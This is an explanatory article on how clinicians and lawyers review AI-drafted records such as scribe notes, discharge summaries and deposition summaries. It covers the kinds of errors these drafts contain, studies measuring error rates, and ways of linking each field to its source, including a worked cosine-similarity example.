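# Human review of AI-drafted clinical and legal records: links to the source and sign-off before the record changes

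## How an AI draft becomes an official record

Human review of AI-drafted records means that a person checks and signs a text written by software before anyone treats it as official. Doctors do this with clinic notes and discharge summaries, lawyers with court filings, and police officers with incident reports. The best-known drafting tool is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also call it ambient documentation or ambient voice technology. Legal tools draft court filings from case law and exhibits, and police reports from the audio of an officer's body camera.

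AI scribes have spread fast in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a national survey from April to October 2025. They estimated that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 42% used AI to write messages to patients and 34% used it to write discharge summaries for patients. A hospital counts towards the 73% whether every doctor there has a scribe or only one clinic does, so the share of notes that begin as AI drafts is probably much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. In the UK, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners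 were using a scribe in August 2025, though the sample may have over-represented doctors who are comfortable with technology.

Figures for law are harder to use because the surveys ask about AI in general. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. The most common use was legal research, so 62% is only an upper limit on the share who draft with AI. Most federal judges do not use AI for the documents they sign. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. Over 60% of respondents had used some AI tool at work, but only two (1.8%) used one to draft documents for filing in a case. Self-reports like these are somewhat unreliable. Fifteen judges said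 they do not use AI in their work after ticking at least one AI tool that they do use.

### What counts as a record

A record is the official document or database entry that other people rely on. A draft is text or data from the AI that has no official standing yet, though its wording may be identical to the record's.

The visit note is the plainest case in medicine. The next clinician reads it, often months later and in a hurry, as do billing staff and, increasingly, the patient. A family doctor who saw nothing of a patient's hospital stay relies on the discharge summary to take over care. Medication and allergy lists are more like databases than documents, and other software depends on them. For example, a prescribing system can warn a doctor about an allergy only if someone has entered it. A message to a patient is in one way the riskiest of these records, because no second professional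 reads it before the patient acts on it.

In law, a brief is a written argument to a court, used by both the judge and the opposing side. A witness statement is the witness's signed account of what happened. Prosecutors use a police report to decide on charges, and defence lawyers and insurers read it afterwards. A court order binds the parties once the judge issues it.

Lawyers use a deposition summary like a record, even though nobody files it. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, away from the courtroom, while a court reporter takes down every word. The transcript is the official document, and the summary is the law firm's digest of it. But lawyers preparing for trial may read the summary instead of the transcript, and its sentences end up in briefs.

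### From source to write

An invented phone call illustrates the steps. A woman who has just joined a general practice in England rings about a rash and speaks to a doctor for six minutes while an AI scribe listens.

The source is the material a draft should be based on. It may be audio, a transcript, earlier chart entries, exhibits, testimony or case law. Here it is the call, because the practice has almost nothing else about her on file. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript that labels each speaker, and this step can introduce errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a system that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. A note can match such a transcript perfectly and still contradict what the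 clinician said.

Next, a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another, turns the transcript into a draft note. It may also draw on entries already in the patient's chart. Unlike a transcript, which should reproduce everything, a note has to be selective, and O'Kane and colleagues point out that deciding what it can safely leave out takes judgement. The draft of the rash call has six fields. A field is any part of a draft that a person can check separately, such as an allergy entry, a date or a single sentence.

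| Field | On the call | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Itchy red bumps on both forearms for four days, since she cut back a hedge | Itchy rash on both forearms, four days, after gardening |
| Allergies | Plasters bring her up in welts, and penicillin did the same when she was a child | Adhesive plasters |
| Medicines | Amlodipine (for blood pressure), 5 mg once a day | Amlodipine 5 mg once daily |
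| Examination | None | Raised red patches on both forearms. No blistering. No sign of infection. |
| Plan | Hydrocortisone 1% cream twice a day for seven days | Hydrocortisone 1% cream twice daily, seven days |
| Follow-up | Ring back in a week, or sooner if it spreads | Review in one week, sooner if spreading |

Two of the fields are wrong. The examination is an unsupported statement, meaning a statement that the source does not bear out; many people call this a hallucination. The patient described her arms over the telephone and nobody looked at them. The allergy field has an omission, a fact that is in the source and belongs in the record but is missing from the draft. Every word in that field is true. (How often real drafts contain such errors varies widely with the tool and the setting.)

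After drafting, the software may attach source links, which connect a field to the exact passage or moment in the source that is said to support it. Clicking on "Adhesive plasters", for example, plays the few seconds in which the patient mentions them. Automated checks may then compare the draft with the source, or with a set of rules, and flag possible errors. Both steps are optional, and neither appears in the five-stage workflow that O'Kane and colleagues describe: recording, transcript, draft, clinician approval, and the patient's chart. Without them, the doctor has only the draft, his memory of the call, and perhaps the transcript.

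That memory may be weaker than it used to be. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves. It cites the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they compose better than what they only read.

The doctor then reviews the draft. Researchers can measure the quality of this review by the detection rate, the share of known errors that reviewers correct before they sign. A cruder measure is the edit rate, the share of the draft's words that reviewers change, whether or not the changes fix anything. If all the known errors are in the allergy and examination fields, a doctor who rewrites only the complaint and the follow-up in his own style has a respectable edit rate but a detection rate of zero.

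Sign-off is when a named person confirms the draft and takes responsibility for it. The write is the step that changes the record, here by entering the note in the patient's chart. The two can happen separately, or even wrongly with the write first, though people tend to think of them as one event because a single button often does both. A gate is a software rule that prevents the write until the required person has signed off.

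An AI scribe can enforce sign-off before the record changes only if it controls writing to the record, and not all scribes do. Ha and colleagues (2025), in a comparison of scribes for primary care included in O'Kane and colleagues' review, found that most of the products left the clinician to copy the note and paste it into the chart. Those products cannot stop an unapproved note from entering the record. Pasting also creates a risk that even a correct note ends up in the wrong patient's chart.

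### Why the signature carries the weight

Suppose the rash becomes infected. A week after the call, a colleague opens the note, sees plasters listed as the only allergy and prescribes flucloxacillin, a type of penicillin commonly used for infected skin. The colleague did not hear the call and relies on the note and the name under it. The recording may no longer exist, because products keep audio and transcripts for different lengths of time, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate.

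The signature makes a person responsible for what the text says. A doctor can explain what he heard, correct the record, and face the consequences if he was careless, whereas a language model cannot testify under oath or be struck off by a medical regulator. The professions have not relaxed this responsibility for AI drafts. The D.C. Bar, which represents lawyers in Washington, holds that the lawyer remains responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output however the work was done, and O'Kane and colleagues write that clinicians remain responsible for the final record.

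When a doctor typed his own note, the writing was itself a kind of check, and signing added little. He could hardly type up an examination he hadn't done without noticing. With an AI scribe, he moves from "author to editor", a phrase that O'Kane and colleagues take from earlier work. By signing, he now vouches that he has read text no person wrote, though he may have read it thoroughly or only glanced at it and thought it looked fine.

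The danger is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" on AI output but questions whether people are effective and consistent enough for that role. It links over-reliance particularly to time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that lead clinics to buy AI scribes. A clinician who saves time by reading less carefully gives up some of the protection that the signature is supposed to provide. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that a polished note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. They also warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for a system's faults. That worry seems fair when the signer had no realistic way to catch the error, but much less so when the signer could have opened the recording with one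 click.

### What there is to check

"Check the draft" can mean at least three different jobs, and they call for different evidence.

One of the reviewer's jobs is to check whether the draft matches the source. For the examination field, this takes no medical training, because anyone who listens to the call can tell that no examination took place. The reviewer has to compare the two in both directions. Checking each field against the source exposes unsupported statements, but it misses the penicillin allergy because the draft has no field about penicillin. To find an omission, the reviewer has to either remember the missing fact or go through the source and check whether each fact reached the draft. Going through the source is slower and uses up the time that the scribe was meant to save.

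The reviewer also has to check whether the source is right. The draft matches the 5 mg of amlodipine the patient reported, but she was reading from an old box, and her previous practice had raised the dose to 10 mg in the spring. A source link would lead to a clear recording of her saying the wrong number. Only evidence from outside the call, such as her prescription history, can confirm the correct dose.

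Someone still has to decide whether the judgement in the draft is sound. The plan accurately reports what the doctor said, but it might still be a poor one. He prescribed a steroid cream for a rash he had not seen, and if the rash is ringworm, a fungal infection, the cream can make it worse. Perhaps he should have asked for a photograph. Comparing the draft with the recording will not lead a reviewer to that question, and a reviewer without clinical training could not answer it.

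Source links help reviewers check that a draft matches its source, but do little for the other two jobs. Reviewers can easily forget this because a link beside a field can look like a mark of approval for the whole field.

Lawyers have long worked with something like source links, so a deposition summary is a useful second example. In an invented lawsuit, a warehouse worker who fell from a loading dock is suing the company. An AI tool has summarised the shift supervisor's 212-page deposition for the worker's lawyer. Each entry in the summary ends with a page and line reference, such as 87:4–11 for page 87, lines 4 to 11. These references are source links because they point to the testimony the summary is based on. A legal citation refers instead to a case, statute or rule, and a lawyer checks it by looking up the law.

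According to one entry in the summary, the supervisor inspected the dock every Monday (34:7–12). Page 34 supports this, but on page 143 she admitted that she carried out no inspections in the month of the accident because she was short of staff. The summary has no entry for page 143. According to another entry, she knew before the accident that the guard rail was loose (87:4–11). But on page 87 she said that a driver had mentioned the rail to her and that she could not remember whether this was before or after the fall.

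Both references are real and lead to the right topic, so a lawyer who only confirms that the pages exist will find nothing wrong. He can spot the overstatement about the rail by reading lines 4 to 11, but to find the missing concession he has to read on to page 143. To check whether the supervisor's memory is honest, he would need to ask the driver or look at the maintenance log. He also has to judge whether her testimony is enough to argue that the company knew of the danger. If he copies the sentence about the rail into a brief, the reference goes with it, and the company's lawyer, who sat through the deposition, will probably be the first to turn to page 87.

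## What AI drafts get wrong, and how often

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed catalogue of errors in AI-drafted clinic notes. In the summer of 2026, the researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and listed the errors. There is much less evidence on legal drafts.

### How errors get in

Some errors arise before the language model writes anything, when speech recognition mistakes one word for another. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews gives the example of "do" and "don't", which sound alike but, if confused, reverse the meaning of a sentence. Drug names can also be confused. In one consultation in the census, a doctor prescribed Cetraben, a moisturising cream, but the note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. This looks like a mishearing,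 but the language model may have swapped the names instead, and a reader can't tell which from the finished note.

Speech recognition can also produce words when nobody is speaking. Much of the research concerns Whisper, a widely used model from OpenAI. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave it sounds other than speech and found that certain invented phrases kept appearing (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*). *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The text was often filler words or phrases that looked like subtitles, most of which a reader would probably notice.

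The same paper cites a more worrying result from Koenecke and colleagues (2024), who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. Roughly 38% of those included something potentially harmful or misleading. Recordings with long pauses had higher rates. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, so the errors affect some speakers more than others, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. All these rates describe speech recognition alone. A scribe that uses another model, or removes silences first, may do better.

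The language model that writes the note can add its own unsupported statements. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the model recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the model wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Leaving the field blank would have been safer in both cases.

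Omissions can be just as serious. One of the three scribes repeatedly dropped the diagnosis. For example, when a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the advice but not the diagnosis. Some information is also missing from the recording. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told The Hospitalist that scribes can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor notices something during an examination and doesn't mention it, replaying the audio will not recover it.

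A note can also attribute a true fact to the wrong person. One scribe recorded a maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which could distort an estimate of inherited risk. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the comments that clinicians at a large US hospital system submitted about an AI scribe in live use between June 2024 and October 2025. Misattribution and mistaken identity made up 9.5% of the safety-related comments, and medication errors made up 18.5%. Only 55 of 470 physicians left any written comment, so these percentages are a poor measure of how often notes go wrong.

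An AI draft may keep something the speaker took back mid-sentence. A clinician in the census proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as care the patient had received. Fox and colleagues found this in only one consultation, so they list it as a type of failure but give no rate. A source link would lead to the clinician proposing the splint, so the reviewer would have to keep listening to hear the correction.

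In the invented rash call, the examination field records an inference as an observation, and real notes contain the same error. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they could not examine the patient as they normally would at this point, yet the note described the rash under physical examination. Other notes recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as done when the patient still had to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Andrews describes a note that called a patient a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein. Each of these errors is based on something that was discussed, so a reviewer who remembers the topic may not notice it.

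### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues used 57 recorded UK primary care consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves, most of which contained deliberate traps. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565. The notes date from 9 to 11 August 2026, except for 121 from a pilot in June. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

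Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched every note twelve times, looking for a particular type of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if they could find any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. About one in ten of the 5,898, or 618, remained.

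Those findings occurred in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Excluding invented identities and dates, which a clinic's record system might have prevented, lowers the figure to 24.8%. The 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors, because several passes could catch the same mistake. This double counting does not affect the 31.3%, which is a share of notes.

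All three scribes had verified failures, in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking them, partly because the best performer received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio. The rate also depended on the consultations used. It was 43.4% for the recorded UK consultations and 13.5% for ten scenarios written by someone who did not know about the traps. A clinic with a different mix of patients could see a quite different rate from the same scribes.

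More than half the findings fell into five clusters:

| What went wrong | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 33 | All three |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | All three |
| Spoken diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 22 | One |
| Relative time, such as "yesterday", turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | Two |
| History from a remote consultation written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | Two |

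The first cluster is probably the most dangerous. It includes errors like the missing penicillin allergy in the rash call and a paracetamol dose at half of what the doctor had specified. The missing diagnoses look like a problem with one product's note format, because the other two scribes had none in that cluster. Two smaller clusters cover plans and options written up as completed actions. Of their 46 findings, 44 were critical under a clinical rubric, meaning they could plausibly change care or safety.

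Two clinicians checked samples of possible errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. Fox, a physician author, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. Fox also designed the study, but an independent clinician then upheld 12 of 12 other verified findings. The samples also contained 13 possible errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, which would make the 20 and the 12 weaker evidence that the verified findings were correct. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot separate these explanations. Including a few deliberately false items in each sample would have helped to distinguish them.

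The measured error rate depended heavily on how strict the reviewing model's instructions were. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors from a fifth of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings. Under strict instructions to reject any possible error it defensibly could, it verified 9.3% of them. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, it verified 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one verified failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% of the same notes under the strict instructions.

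The 31.3% figure is best understood as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute. The lenient standard is arguably closer to the job of a doctor about to sign, though many of the resulting corrections would be minor.

The authors carried out the study at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI applications. McKay's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* identifies Fox as its chief executive and healthcare as a target industry. The company benefits if buyers conclude that scribes need testing and that a vendor's own error rate means little. However, the study used none of Composo's commercial products, and its authors published all the prompts and every finding with the supporting transcript evidence. They withheld the scribes' names and the full notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck the figures for each product.

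### Physicians' ratings and the comparison with human notes

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts for errors. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and inaccurate or misattributed details from the conversation in 9.3%. They had concerns about bias in four of the rated drafts (1.1%).

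The paper reports that 94.7% of the notes were free of significant errors, but its definition of "significant" was strict. Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it, and only ratings of 4 and 5 counted. The 36 errors rated 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and an instruction to increase a dose that contradicted the treatment plan. Counting milder concerns too, 68% of the notes had no problems.

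The physicians were volunteers, and they typically rated a note about four hours after the visit. Their ratings drew on their own recollection rather than a systematic comparison with a transcript, so a detail they had forgotten could go missing from the note without anyone counting it. For that reason 94.7% is probably somewhat generous, although it describes a scribe from 2024 and current products may be better. (The median edit rate was 9%.)

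Neither study shows whether AI notes are worse than the ones they replace. Reddy and colleagues tested this for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides healthcare to American veterans. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the test, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which came from AI. They used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which covers ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, and has a maximum score of 50 points.

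The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in every case. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was widest for acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. The gap was narrower for chest pain, where the human notes scored 42.2 and the AI notes 34.8, according to epocrates. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, scoring 1.23 points lower on a five-point scale.

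This was a hard test for the scribes in some respects. Two of the recordings had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask. The test also compared raw AI drafts with finished human notes, so it cannot show how good a draft is after a clinician has edited it. The university's announcement dates the publication to April 2026 but doesn't say when the tests took place, so the scribes tested may be considerably older than that.

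By contrast, a smaller trial found that AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments, and the average scores were 37.06 out of 40 for AI and 34.6 for clinicians. Such scores depend a lot on who gives them. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on the PDQI-9 barely correlated (r = 0.07). That kind of disagreement could easily explain a difference of two or three points across 18 pairs, but it is much less likely to explain the 23-point gap in the VHA's back pain case.

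### Why published rates differ so much

Published error rates often count different things. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare 450 AI notes with their transcripts sentence by sentence. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) summarises an Ontario government audit in which staff tested 20 approved scribes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) adds that the test used just two simulated conversations. These results look wildly inconsistent until the units are set out:

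| Study | What the percentage counts | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified failure | AI models with strict instructions | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an error that risked serious harm | The physician who saw the patient | 5.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with unsupported content | Two doctors per note, with a senior doctor settling disagreements | 1.47% |
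| Ontario audit | Products that fabricated anything | Clinical and technical staff | 45% |

The error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Asgari and colleagues found 191 sentences with unsupported content in 450 notes, or 1.47% of sentences. If each had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. The Ontario figure has the opposite problem, because a product that fabricated one detail counts the same as one that did so constantly.

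Reviewers also disagree about how much inference a note may contain. If a patient describes wheezing and uses an inhaler, one reviewer may accept "asthma" in the history and another may call it unsupported. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor's researchers in which the share of content flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inference counted as supported. Both figures could be accurate under their own rules, but a vendor has an obvious reason to prefer the lower one.

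Omissions are particularly hard to count, because someone has to decide what belonged in the note. They make up 54% to 86% of all errors in several earlier audits by human reviewers but only 23.1% in the census. The lower share does not show that newer scribes leave less out, because the reviewing models upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. The models could also reject an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which was the reason for a quarter of the rejected omissions in a sample. An allergy in the narrative but not in the allergy list might therefore not be counted as an omission, although prescribing software would miss it.

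The results are closer when both are counted per note. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and the Davis physicians reported one in 18%. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the Davis physicians could report anything they would have included themselves, even if no one had said it aloud.

Some of the variation comes from the software. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues made the model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, this produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 when the model wrote the note directly. A product update might also change the error rate, so even a good measurement can go out of date.

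How quickly it does so is disputed in Ontario. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk dismisses the audit's tests as several years old and says that newer systems are better. The C.D. Howe Institute says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The census tested three scribes from a year later and found fabricated content in all of them, so newer products have not eliminated the problem. The two tests are too different to show whether it has shrunk.

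### Legal drafts

The best-known error in legal drafts is the invented authority, a case or statute that does not exist. A lawyer who looks it up will usually find out within minutes. A real authority that does not support the point is harder to catch, because the lawyer has to read it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services. For example, a lawyer might ask whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, and the tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that does not support that answer. Courts have sanctioned people over both errors.

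Misstated case facts, such as the deposition summary's overstatement about the guard rail, are a separate problem because searching case law would not reveal them.

The standard measurement of legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. It tested tools that search a legal database and then write an answer from what they find. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. Rates were much higher in a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, which asked general chatbots about federal court cases. They ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are useful mainly as history.

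Later papers disagree on what the Stanford figure means. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes it as the share of responses with fabricated citations, which is narrower than hallucination in general. An answer can be wrong while citing only real cases, as the public defender found, so the figure does not establish that up to a third of answers contained an invented case.

Newer measurements don't clearly show that the problem is going away by itself. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated legal citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and results from a chatbot working from memory are a poor guide to the performance of research tools that search a database. For commercial research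 tools, *Commit or Abstain?* still relied on the Stanford figures of 17% to 33% in October 2026. A lawyer choosing such a tool today should treat those figures as a reason to test it, not as an estimate of its current error rate.

The method of counting matters in law too. The full title of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* states that the coverage of the reference database determines the reported hallucination rate. If a real statute is missing from the database, an automatic check may count a correct citation to it as invented. Checking only that an authority exists creates the opposite error, because every real case passes, even an irrelevant one.

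Rates for misstated case facts are harder to find. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in AI summaries and focuses on helping people find omissions and unsupported claims. The clinical figures are a poor substitute for a measured legal rate because a deposition can run to hundreds of pages, and its summary has far more chances for error than the note of a short consultation.

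## How each field is linked to its source

A lawyer with a 212-page transcript, or a doctor with a full waiting room, will not reread the whole source to check one line of a draft. A source link takes them straight to a passage. Software can make the link before, while or after the model writes. A link made before or during writing may show where a statement came from, while one made afterwards shows only the closest passage the software could find.

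### Making a link

The simplest method is to number the lines of the transcript and tell the model to cite a line after each statement. In the rash call, it might write "Amlodipine 5 mg once daily" and cite line 23. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, describes this approach as efficient because a single pass produces both the text and the citations. But the model predicts the line number just as it predicts any other word, so the number can be wrong. Software can reject a citation to line 75 of a 60-line transcript, but it can't tell from the number alone that line 23 is about the hedge rather than amlodipine.

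These links are often too coarse to be much use. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a prominent version in which the model ends each sentence with a number that refers to an entire source document. Such a link might be enough when the source is a half-page letter, but not when it is a deposition.

A model that chooses which statements get a link may choose badly. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, gave people and 11 models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. Mistral Small picked sentences containing numbers 22.6% less often than people did, and Llama 70B picked sentences containing personal names 20.1% less often. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within 2% of people on numbers, so not every model has this problem, and Wikipedia articles are very different from clinical records. Still,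 reviewers need to check doses and dates, and requiring a link for every field keeps the model from choosing to leave them unlinked.

Another method is to extract the passages first and write only from them. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects relevant passages, plans which of them each sentence will use, and then writes one sentence at a time, so each sentence is linked to its source before it is written. In the rash call, this should prevent the false examination, because no passage shows anyone examining the patient.

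Extracting passages first can still lead to errors. If the model extracts the remark about plasters but not the one about penicillin, the note will omit the penicillin. The model can also embellish an extracted passage when it turns it into a sentence. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, extracting facts first produced more major hallucinations than writing the note directly, which suggests that the order of the steps does little to guarantee accuracy.

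A checklist can make extraction more systematic. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave a model a list of what a doctor needs to know about a patient with heart failure. The model extracted those items from the patient's old notes and wrote a summary from them, with references at the bottom giving the type and date of each source note. Eight physicians tried the summaries on real charts from 2017 to 2023. They valued the references, but some wanted to see the source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling to the bottom. Even with that change, a physician given a reference to a note would still have to find the right sentence in it.

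Software can check a link more strictly if the model has to quote the source word for word. An ordinary text search then shows whether the quotation appears there. This is probably the most reliable check available at this stage, because it involves no judgement about meaning.

But a real quotation may not prove the statement beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, yet the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The gap may be smaller for clinic notes, which stay closer to their source than answers about guidelines do. In the rash call, though, the model could easily support "Raised red patches on both forearms" with the patient's own words about red bumps on her arms. The quotation would be genuine but would not show that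 anybody had examined her.

A quotation can also mislead because of where it starts or stops. For example, an exact text search for "allergic to penicillin" would find a match inside "not allergic to penicillin". *AegisVox* (2026), a paper on privacy in recorded speech, prints instructions that fix the quotations in advance. Software extracts a list of facts from the conversation, each with its source quotation, and freezes the list before the model writes the note. Every item in the note must then point to a fact on the list and copy its quotation in full. This stops the writing model from cropping quotations, but the extraction step could still crop them.

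Some developers accept near matches, because models often change punctuation or drop a word when they quote. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a tool for judging whether research papers are new. The tool accepts a quotation if its matching score exceeds 0.6 and otherwise flags it as not found. That tolerance seems reasonable for a literature search, but in a medical note the dropped word might be "not", which would reverse the meaning.

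The remaining method is to let the model write freely and find sources for the text afterwards. This works on any text, including sentences the doctor has typed or edited. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare this method with citing during writing. Adding citations afterwards gave better coverage, while citing during writing favoured precision. They also found that citing during writing was slower, whereas *C²-Cite* reports that tracing sources afterwards takes extra computation. The two papers are probably describing different versions of each method. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, the timing mattered less than how well the software retrieved relevant passages.

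### The click-to-inspect system

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a system that finds support afterwards. It summarises years of a patient's notes, and a doctor who clicks on any sentence in the summary sees the original note beside it, scrolled to a highlighted sentence. The software makes the links as follows:

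1. It splits each source note into sentences.
2. An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns every sentence, in both the summary and the notes, into a long list of numbers. This list is the sentence's embedding, and sentences with related meanings should have similar embeddings.
3. The software compares each summary sentence with every sentence in the note it came from and gives each pair a score, the cosine similarity.
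4. It links the summary sentence to the highest-scoring source sentence and ignores the rest.
5. If the score is 0.70 or more, it classes the summary sentence as verified. If not, it classes the sentence as unverified, but the doctor can still click on it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

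The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two embeddings score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 after clinicians in the team reviewed the quality of the matches, and they say nobody formally validated it. They show only one link per summary sentence to keep the screen simple, although that sentence may draw on several sentences in a note. If one sentence in the note names amlodipine and the next gives the dose, the doctor sees support for only half of the field.

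The single link could also hide a contradiction. In the deposition summary, the entry about Monday inspections would link to page 34, and the lawyer would never see the supervisor's admission on page 143 if it were only the second-best match.

### Why similarity is not support

Suppose the woman with the rash has her old notes sent over, and one of them contains the sentence "Allergic to penicillin". The AI summary gets this backwards and states "Not allergic to penicillin". A much simplified embedding shows why the software might accept it. Imagine that each embedding has just three numbers, which measure how much the sentence concerns penicillin, allergy and negation:

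- "Allergic to penicillin" = (3, 3, 0)
- "Not allergic to penicillin" = (3, 3, 1)

The cosine similarity is 18 / (√18 × √19), or about 0.97, so the software would link the false statement to the sentence that contradicts it and class the statement as verified. The score would fall below 0.70 only if the third number, for negation, were more than 4.3, which would give negation more weight than either penicillin or allergy.

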